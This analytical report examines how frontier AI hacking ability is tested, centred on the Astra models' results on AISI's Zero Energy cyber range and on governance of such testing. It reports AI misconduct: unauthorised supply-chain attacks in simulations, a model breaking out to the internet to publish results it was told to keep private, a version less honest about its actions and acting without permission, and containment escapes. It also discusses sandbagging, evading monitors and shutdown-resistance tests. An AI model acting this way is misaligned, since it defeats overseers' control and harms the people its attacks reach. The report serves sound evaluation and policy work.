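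Astra found zero-days in several kinds of product. One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Another let a phone app that had permission to read text messages also change or delete them. OpenAI's system card mentions a third, in a cloud database, that let someone without an account read and alter any data in it. These findings extend the evidence for the zero-day condition well beyond OpenAI's two products.

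### Two uses of "hardened"

Irregular also reported that Astra made no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI included this finding in the system card that rated Astra as Critical.

The two companies' browser tests show how both statements could be true. In Irregular's test, Astra ran code inside the browser, but Irregular had disabled the content sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed another exploit to get through. In OpenAI's test, Astra got through the sandbox of the official release. If a fully protected, up-to-date browser counts as fully hardened, Astra has broken into at least one such target, and Irregular's result applies only to its own runs.

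The conditions could explain that difference. OpenAI's browser attack took 41 hours in total, with web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. In Irregular's tests, the models had no access to the public internet and worked under fixed limits. Astra might have done better there with the resources it had at OpenAI.

Irregular may also use "fully hardened" in a stricter sense. It described the phone in its test as modern and up to date but did not count the attack as a success against a fully hardened target. The attack started from an app that could already read the messages, and it added only the ability to change them. To take over the phone from outside, Astra would have had to defeat much more of the phone's protections.

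Irregular's finding does not contradict the Critical rating, because OpenAI's definition requires only "hardened" targets, but it does limit what can be concluded from the rating. Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many real products, but the public evidence of success against a product with all its standard protections comes mainly from OpenAI's own two tests. The rating is still reasonable, because OpenAI's policy is to assume a model has reached a threshold when the company cannot rule it out.

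### The Zero Energy range

The evidence for the end-to-end condition became much stronger on 1 December, when AISI published results from its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

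According to Help Net Security, the network has three systems of accounts and permissions, one each for the company's office work, network management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software on the machines looks for malicious activity. The agent starts on its own machine with a connection to the network but no account on it. It must gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part and prove it by submitting the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can reuse as a credential.

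AISI had laid out a 32-step route through The Last Ones using common weaknesses, but it deliberately planted no route in Zero Energy and gave the agent no hints. This made failure harder to interpret, since the network might have had no way in. To succeed, an agent had to find a weakness that AISI's designers and reviewers had missed or had not thought exploitable.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
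|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | No success |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | No success |

An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* refers to the newer model's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long.

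The consistency is as important as the speed. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level, which is still higher than the 60% that Mythos Preview achieved on the much easier Last Ones. Unlike GPT-5.5 in Fudan University's tests, the two Astra models reached the goal in every attempt that the testers' equipment did not cut short.

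### Research during an attack

AISI reported that both models did original security research during their runs. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography, the inner workings of operating systems, and the analysis of protocols (the rules machines use to communicate). AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges.

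The older ranges gave models less reason to do this kind of research. An agent in The Last Ones could get far by recognising familiar weaknesses, such as a reused password, and applying known methods. When known methods fail, an agent has to work out why, think of another explanation for what it observes, and find a way to test it. Earlier models may therefore have been capable of such research even though they did not do it in the older ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is better evidence of a real improvement, because that model faced the same problem.

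This ability is relevant to the end-to-end condition, which requires a new strategy. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers thought the results supported a Critical rating for both models. This outside support is important because OpenAI had relied mostly on evidence for the other condition in September. Its strength depends on whether Zero Energy was hardened enough, which is debatable given the limits AISI lists.

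Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year, but progress still outpaced them. GPT-6 Astra had been available for almost three months when AISI published the results.

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that the models "blew through" the defences in the first test. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI saw no evidence that progress would slow. The failed forecast is a reason to distrust confident predictions about how long a test will last, including those based on the effort put into designing it. Experts spent five months building a range on which both Astra models scored 100%, so it can now compare them only on time and cost.

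### How the test conditions affected the result

AISI intended the models to start outside the company's protected systems and first break into its outward-facing machines. A fault in the range's router instead let them pass as machines inside the network and reach the protected services directly. This made the test easier and means the results are not evidence that the models could have gained initial access.

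However, the advantage was not enough for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models also had no login details, whereas a real intruder who deceives an employee often gains the employee's account as well as a machine. AISI compares the models' position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold, a common starting point for security tests.

AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well on the range's layers of virtual machines. One of them, Credential Guard, isolates stored login secrets from the rest of a computer. Turning these protections off probably made the test easier, since the goal was to obtain a login secret. How much easier depends on whether the models' attack routes would have run into them, and AISI would need another test to find out.

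The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. This made the range easier to attack than a company that installs every update immediately, but it may not have been much easier than many real companies, which also fall behind. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, which suggests that the safe period for fixing them has become short.

The lack of cloud services could have made the range easier or harder to attack. Most organisations use cloud services to manage accounts and detect attacks, and the range lacked these defences. But cloud accounts also give attackers more ways in, as the ConnectWise case showed. The range was harder to attack than many real networks because it had no employees to deceive and no old, forgotten systems to exploit. Its small size made it easier, since agents in the Fudan tests spent much of their time on machines that brought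 them no closer to their goal.

The lack of internet access held the models back, and AISI thinks that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human expert directing the agent could improve the results. It therefore calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models could do in this network, but the faulty router and missing protections may have raised their success rate above what they would achieve in a better protected one.

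OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so an ordinary customer would have had much more trouble using Astra for this attack. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has separate filters and monitors to back up these refusals. AISI monitored the models' actions itself, a sensible precaution given that it had found Astra making unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations.

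The goal was narrower than that of most real attacks. The agent could stop once it had the administrator's password hash. It did not have to find valuable documents, copy them out of the network or keep its access for months. Zero Energy therefore tested one difficult part of a campaign, but not the operational capabilities an agent would need to run one without human support.

### The argument about active defence

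The largest remaining limit of the tests was that nobody responded to the attacks. In April, AISI planned to simulate networks with both security software on the machines and real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. According to AISI, its ranges still had neither in July. Zero Energy added automated security software, but no team or AI agent that could investigate an alert, isolate a machine or cancel a stolen password.

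Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh, who warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or as evidence that it could evade a capable security team. But he noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. According to Help Net Security, he considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

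These views are compatible because organisations differ so much. The lack of defenders in Zero Energy is realistic for a firm like the valve-maker, but it leaves a serious gap in the evidence about large banks.

Irregular's evasion tests provide the most direct evidence of how well models avoid detection. Astra scored 52% on these tests, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it improved greatly on long attacks and reached 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. If an attack required three acts of evasion and each succeeded 52% of the time, the agent would remain undetected in about 14% of attempts. This estimate assumes that the three acts are independent and as difficult as Irregular's exercises. It also rests on few exercises, since the whole Atomic set has only 22 challenges.

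The pattern is different from early 2025, when Google DeepMind found that an experimental Gemini model was much better at evasion exercises than at exploiting flaws. The tests differ too much to compare scores directly. Still, progress on exploitation does not guarantee equal progress on stealth, so developers or testers who track only exploitation could overestimate how well a model would do against a bank.

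Zero Energy offers some evidence in the other direction, because both Astra models succeeded despite the automated security software. They may still have set off many alarms that nobody acted on. The Fudan tests had found agents getting past antivirus software while leaving plenty of warnings for a human defender. Models in AISI's earlier ranges had no reason to avoid setting off alarms, so their behaviour there may understate how careful they could be when told to hide.

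A fast attack can also defeat a security team, because it may end before anyone responds to an alarm. Some attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access in under three hours. Against the stronger defences of Zero Energy, the fastest run took more than five hours, and the median run by the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over 15. That would give a team working around the clock time to respond if it noticed the attack early, but not an office that closes for the weekend. A median run that began at six on Friday evening would end on Saturday morning with GPT-6.2 Astra, or early on Sunday afternoon with GPT-6 Astra.

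Defenders can also use automated agents. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that AI attackers' success rates fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender closed connections and changed security rules during the attack. The company develops such software, so it has an interest in the result, but even in its own tests automated defence did not always work.

Real organisations may struggle to use this kind of defence freely. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that the main obstacles are organisational rather than technical. An attacker can let an agent experiment on someone else's network, but a defender must avoid disrupting the business. A wrongly blocked connection might stop payments at a bank or a machine in a hospital. The NCSC therefore recommends starting with low-risk actions, many of which have the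 agent advise a person instead of changing a system directly.

That caution slows defenders down, and Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout argues in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that teams working at human speed will struggle against attacks at machine speed. His company sells security products, but Chismon shares the concern that automated attacks may grow faster than automated defence. Ferguson also accepts that a wrong defensive action can do as much damage as an attack, so faster automation alone would not solve the problem.

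Attacks outside the laboratory show that weaker agents can already strain defenders. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers exploited known flaws with common tools, but their agents worked quickly, persistently and cheaply. Some attacks broke into systems or put services out of action. The NCSC warned that the volume and duration of the attacks could overwhelm an organisation, so even a noisy agent may succeed by creating more work than the defenders can handle.

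Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. This shows that AI-assisted attackers can harm a major organisation, but not that an agent acted alone or stayed hidden from a capable security team. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* summarises the NCSC's review of 337 incidents, which found that AI had not enabled any new class of attack and that most successful attackers still relied on familiar weaknesses. The original research in Zero Energy therefore goes beyond what the NCSC had observed from real attackers.

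On this evidence, Astra-level models without safeguards would probably succeed against many networks that nobody watches closely, if they could first get in. The evasion scores and the length of the Zero Energy runs suggest that a capable team monitoring a network around the clock would often have a chance to stop them. How often is unknown, because no published test has put an Astra model against such a team. Mathur reports that AISI's next version of Zero Energy will have stronger network isolation and separate starting points inside and outside the network, but these changes would not add active defenders.

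## How continuous study works and who carries it out

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between 10 and 13 November 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, and AISI published its results on 1 December. The results cover one version of the model, in one scaffold, on a network that nobody was defending. They will become a less reliable guide to the danger as people build better tools around the model and other developers catch up.

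### Why one test before release is not enough

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an early guide for developers, warned that new abilities and risks can appear during a model's development and after its deployment. Later tests confirmed this. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that the first had failed to complete, and a larger token budget or a better scaffold lets an unchanged model do more.

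Test results also go out of date. In February 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues) listed the best performance on 11 security and programming benchmarks. The top score it listed for CyberGym was 28.9%, but by October GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had reached 84.5%. Its figure of 55% for Cybench was already too low when it was published, since Irregular had reported 82% in November 2025.

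A second round of tests can change a decision. After OpenAI's August warning about Astra, many research jobs involving the model or hacking stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Further tests then led OpenAI to confirm the Critical rating.

A new version of a model can also behave worse than the previous one. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the company dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without asking permission. Tests of GPT-6 Astra could not have revealed either problem.

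Repeating an existing test is cheap, though people who can build and interpret such tests are scarce. Twelve typical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range cost about $2,000 in tokens, while the range took five months to build. AISI has also released a tool that stops testing once the estimate is precise enough and continues where it is still uncertain. Evaluators can therefore rerun old tests often and save their experts' time for new ones.

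### When to test

METR found that developers' policies commonly schedule testing during training, before deployment and after deployment. A full programme also needs a test before the developer's own staff start using the model.

Tests during training give a company time to prepare. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development, so a test run only on the finished model would come too late. Running a long cyber range on every checkpoint would be impractical, but a developer can run short tests of single skills often and run the range when scores on them jump.

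The case for testing models before internal use became much stronger in July 2026. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed within about a week, both involving models unavailable to the public. One was the Hugging Face breach. In the other, OpenAI had told a model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. Employees may also misuse an internal model without safeguards, or outsiders may steal it.

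Before release, evaluators should test the version that customers will get, both with and without its filters. Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once they release it, so they also have to consider what others could do by retraining it. Zhuo and colleagues point out that a little retraining can undo a model's learned refusals.

After release, models should be reassessed at regular intervals and whenever a relevant change occurs. Under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about six months, so a downloadable model with similar capabilities could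 appear before the first scheduled review. Quarterly checks would reduce the time such a change could go unnoticed.

### What to test and what to watch

Tests of single skills are quick and can locate a weakness. Irregular's tests, for example, showed that Astra had improved at exploiting flaws but hardly at all at evasion. Zhuo and colleagues found that the benchmarks of early 2026 left out important steps, including combining several exploits and controlling hijacked machines. Cyber ranges test whether a model can link the steps, but they also need versions with active defenders. A third group of tests has to cover the operational capabilities.

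Evaluators must also consider whether a model is showing its full ability. AISI has published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. Poor results may also come from a bad scaffold, and a developer that wants a low score has little reason to look for a better scaffold.

Evidence from outside the laboratory helps evaluators interpret test scores. The open-weight lag indicates how soon an ability that one company restricts will be available to everyone. Threat intelligence, or evidence of what attackers are doing, can show which models they use, as the FBI's alert about ARTEX did. Incident reports show methods and failures that the tests have missed.

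A forecast that turns out to be wrong is still useful if evaluators wrote it down beforehand. AISI had made a definite prediction about Zero Energy, so its surprise at the result was evidence that it had underestimated the pace of progress.

### A year in the record of an imagined model

Suppose that evaluators follow a model called Larch for a year. They agree in advance to retest it after any change to the model or the tools around it. They also agree on two triggers for stronger safeguards:

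- If a success in an undefended range costs less than $250 on average, the developer must check the identity of customers who use Larch for security work.
- If Larch completes a range with active defenders in more than 2 of 20 attempts, only vetted customers may use it for that work.

The expected cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. In the first quarter an attempt costs $90 and succeeds one time in ten, so each success costs $900 on average.

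| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Release | Stronger scaffold becomes public | Token price halves | New checkpoint |
| Undefended range, completed | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 | Not rerun | 12 of 20 |
| Expected cost per success | $900 | $200 | $100 | $75 |
| Defended range, completed | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Not rerun | 5 of 20 |
| Kept running for a week against attempts to shut it down | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Not rerun | 0 of 20 |
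| Outside signals | None | None | An open-weight model matches Larch's first-quarter results; a bank reports a method the range lacks | None |
| Response | Record a baseline | Identity checks | Warn defenders; add the method to the range | Vetted customers only |

The model itself has not changed in the second quarter, so a developer that tested only new versions would have missed the improvement. If the scaffold had made no difference, a gap as large as 2 versus 9 would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The cost falls below $250, which triggers identity checks.

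In the third quarter the evaluators only need to redo a calculation, because the price affects the cost of an attack but not its success rate. The open-weight model matters more, because restricting Larch no longer keeps its first-quarter abilities from anyone. The useful response is to warn likely victims. The bank's report gives the evaluators a reason to change the range before the next test.

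The new checkpoint then completes the defended range five times, which triggers the stronger safeguard. The rise from 9 to 12 in the undefended range would not have justified the safeguard, since a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Any such trigger will sometimes be wrong. A model with a true success rate of 10% would complete the defended range more than twice in 20 attempts about a third of the time, and one with a rate of 25% would fail to set off the trigger about 9% of the time. More attempts would reduce both errors. The evaluators should decide which error they would rather make before they see the results.

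Larch survives none of the 20 attempts to shut it down, though this result is compatible with a true survival rate of up to about 14%. It is therefore probably not a fully autonomous agent. But by the fourth quarter, it could do serious damage for an operator who paid its bills and replaced its servers.

### The HACCA report's recommendations

In the HACCA report, Ee and colleagues put understanding the threat first, because governments could otherwise invest in the wrong defences or at the wrong time. They recommend that governments track the offensive and operational capabilities that define a HACCA, and how quickly these spread. They want both small and large models tested, since a small model may be easier to hide inside a victim's network.

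They recommend two levels of scaffold. A simple one approximates an inexperienced attacker with an ordinary model, and an advanced one approximates a government that has spent months improving it. They also want evaluators to publish the expected cost per success, because a criminal who can retry cheaply cares more about that cost than about the success rate. A model that succeeded in 5% of its attempts, at $8 per attempt, would cost $160 per success, about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. This comparison assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts.

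Their other main proposal is a system for sharing information about incidents, with common categories, reporting deadlines and protected channels for technical details. An autonomous attack might leave traces with a cloud company in one country, a bank in another and a victim in a third, none of which could recognise the whole campaign. A central clearing house would collect the reports and look for connections. Ee and colleagues suggest several possible hosts, including the US standards agency NIST and the Frontier Model Forum, and note that detection may require an international body.

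| Recommendation | Practice by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test whole attacks in realistic networks with simulated defenders | AISI, Irregular and developers test whole attacks; Fudan University included an AI defender, but nobody has published such a test of an Astra model |
| Test operational capabilities | Several experiments on replication, but no regular public results across all five tactics |
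| Use simple and advanced scaffolds | Both exist, but few results compare them on the same model |
| Report the expected cost of a success | AISI reported the median cost of a success on Zero Energy; many other results give only success rates |
| Study how abilities spread | AISI, Epoch AI and Lyptus Research have all estimated the open-weight lag |
| Standardise incident reports | Public reports still differ in detail and in what they count |
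| Create a clearing house | None publicly known |

The lack of common categories already makes it hard to say how many incidents there have been. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six incidents and, in September, began a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Two months later California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Without an agreed scale, readers can't tell whether OpenAI left many incidents out of its public reports or California is counting much less serious ones.

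### Who tests, and what they can see

Developers have the most access to a model because they can test every checkpoint, read its reasoning and change its training. But they also have the strongest interest in a result that allows its release.

Unusually for a government body, AISI gets access to models before launch through voluntary agreements. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes one such pre-launch test, run with OpenAI's filters off. AISI works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so it can test models from competing companies on the same range, which no developer is well placed to do.

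Access before launch may still be too short for the most important tests. The 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken roughly 185 hours one after another, nearly twice the length of AISI's four-day testing period, so AISI must have run several at once. Parallel runs cannot shorten a test of whether an agent can keep its access to a network for six weeks. Such a test would have to start earlier in development or continue after release.

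The American counterpart is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. The two countries agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and later that year their institutes jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Unlike those tests, their July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 required no permission because the model is open-weight, but they could test only what its hosting allowed.

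CAISI appears to have been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Political influence could affect which models it tests, or how soon it warns about them, even if its measurements remain sound.

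The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works mainly on methods. Its members met in Seoul in 2026 to discuss best practice and open questions in evaluation. Few governments could build a range like Zero Energy, and shared methods would make it easier for a small country's institute to rely on another institute's results.

Private evaluators fill many of the gaps. The company Irregular tests models' hacking skills for AI developers, while others examine whether models stay under control. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work with OpenAI's internal systems. Depending on the assessment, they may receive saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, according to ITPro. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement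 learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, not hacking ability.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms for Apollo, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

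OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who thinks the agreements fall well short of that. Only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders discover what they have overlooked.

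OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, which answers part of the objection, but an employee with a serious concern may hesitate if the company has to know about the conversation first. The arrangement should be better at checking the claims OpenAI wants checked than at finding problems nobody has mentioned to the assessors.

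### OpenAI's stages and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to each next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it knows least about how the model will behave. Once people use the model for practical work, the company has to loosen the isolation, so it depends more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding software.

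IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI employees can give internally deployed models access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI watches especially for attempts by these models to get round security limits or send data to unauthorised places.

The company also has its strongest models continually try to escape from the research environment. This testing has to be continuous because a containment system that holds against one model may fail against the next, so the results go out of date, as they do in tests of hacking skill. The model that reached the internet in September got out through a fault in the network's configuration, although OpenAI had been strengthening its isolation since July.

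A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documents would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration, because engineers cannot yet predict the behaviour that comes with each new level of ability as well as they can predict an aircraft's.

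In 2024 AISI published a template for part of a safety case that argues a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. OpenAI can no longer make that argument for Astra, so it has to argue that its safeguards hold. This requires different evidence, which comes from attempts to escape isolation, deceive the monitors and attack the filters. Hacking tests are still necessary because they show how strong an opponent the safeguards must withstand.

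As with its capability thresholds, OpenAI both writes the safety cases and decides whether they are good enough. Outside assessments are meant to complement them, but OpenAI has not given the assessors a veto.

### Voluntary access and legal powers

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

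A company can hardly treat such a request as optional when the same government has just forced a competitor to withdraw its products. Outsiders also struggle to judge whether the government uses this influence well. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose how the framework works.

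In September the president and six AI companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside evaluator and have a board committee oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass audits whose results can't be compared.

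Since 2 August 2026, EU law has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that December, after both had disclosed break-ins during cyber tests.

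Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's reach, according to another report by The Next Web. If they are right, this is an important gap, because the incidents that prompted the investigations happened during testing rather than through products on sale. For risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight, OpenAI applies its own governance framework to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases.

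Defenders of voluntary access can point to AISI, which receives unreleased models with their filters off and has published unwelcome findings about several of the companies that supply them. A legal demand might produce less cooperation, because a company under investigation has reasons to disclose only what it must. But voluntary access depends on each company's continued goodwill and does nothing about a developer that declines to take part, which is where legal powers are most useful. Used as a last resort, those powers would also strengthen the voluntary system, because companies would know they could still face a legal demand if they refused to cooperate.

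InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed an intermediate approach, in which common standards would require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability limit. They do not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI says that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and cites the drawbacks of its own pause, when it did not know what its competitors were doing.

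OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. Perplexity alone would be a poor trigger for cyber-offence, because much of the improvement in cyber capabilities has come from longer reasoning and larger token budgets. OpenAI proposes to combine it with other evaluations, and the limits would have to depend mostly on those.

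Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could agree on common tests faster than a legislature could. But it would have the same weakness as the accord unless people outside the three companies could examine the evidence and object.

### How much to publish

Evaluators disagree about how much of their work to make public. Published tasks and scaffolds let others check a result and find mistakes. Publication also helps defenders, who need to know which weaknesses agents exploit and what their attacks look like.

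The argument for secrecy is that publishing a detailed test can teach attackers and inflate later scores. A good attack scaffold is even more dangerous, as ARTEX showed. Ee and colleagues advise against a public competition to get the most hacking ability out of a model, because it would reward people for building and publishing the kind of agent that testers fear.

Evaluators can give the public most of what it needs without releasing such tools. They can publish the version tested, the number of attempts, the token budget, the cost and the defences present while withholding the scaffold and the exploits. Other evaluators can check the withheld parts under confidentiality. Readers would no longer depend on the developer alone, but they would have to trust the other evaluators, so this only partly meets the demand for openness. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026)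 gives some of this context by stating that the filters were off and that the results do not describe the public product.

### Whether defenders should train attack agents

Zhuo and colleagues want to go beyond testing the models that companies happen to release. They argue that security has long depended on skilled attackers being too scarce to design an attack for every small target. Agents remove that limit because each extra attempt takes few resources.

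They consider the usual protections inadequate against such attackers. A model can still work out new exploits when known ones are removed from its training data, output filters may miss an attack made up of harmless-looking steps, and anyone who has downloaded a model can get around its refusals and access controls.

One proposal is for defenders to develop strong attack agents first. Researchers would build tests that cover the whole attack, then train agents to find flaws in real software rather than follow a fixed procedure. The agents would stay inside audited cyber ranges. Researchers would then use the agents' findings to train separate agents that only defend, a process called distillation.

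The most serious objection is that the proposal creates the danger it is supposed to prevent, because a thief who stole a specially trained attack agent would not need to spend months improving an ordinary model. Zhuo and colleagues rely on restricted ranges to contain the agents, but the incidents of summer 2026 showed how easily a range can fail. An audit afterwards would discover an attack on outsiders too late, so the proposal needs live monitoring and isolation that defenders have tested against an agent at least as strong as the one being contained.

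It may also be hard to keep the resulting agents purely defensive. Repairing a flaw takes much of the knowledge needed to exploit it, and GLM-5.3 has already turned published Firefox fixes into exploits. Zhuo and colleagues could answer that general-purpose training produces these skills anyway. Astra found zero-days without being a dedicated attack model, so not training such agents would not stop models from gaining the ability.

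This reply is convincing for finding flaws, because models can already do it and defenders can fix what the agent discovers. It is weaker for evasion and replication. Irregular found that Astra is weak at evasion, and a watchful security team depends on that weakness. Training an agent to hide would give it the skill that current models most clearly lack. Defenders do need practice against quiet opponents, but they could first practise against existing models that are instructed to avoid detection or directed by human experts. Nobody has published a test of how well this would work with an Astra model, so the case for training a stealthier one has yet to be made.
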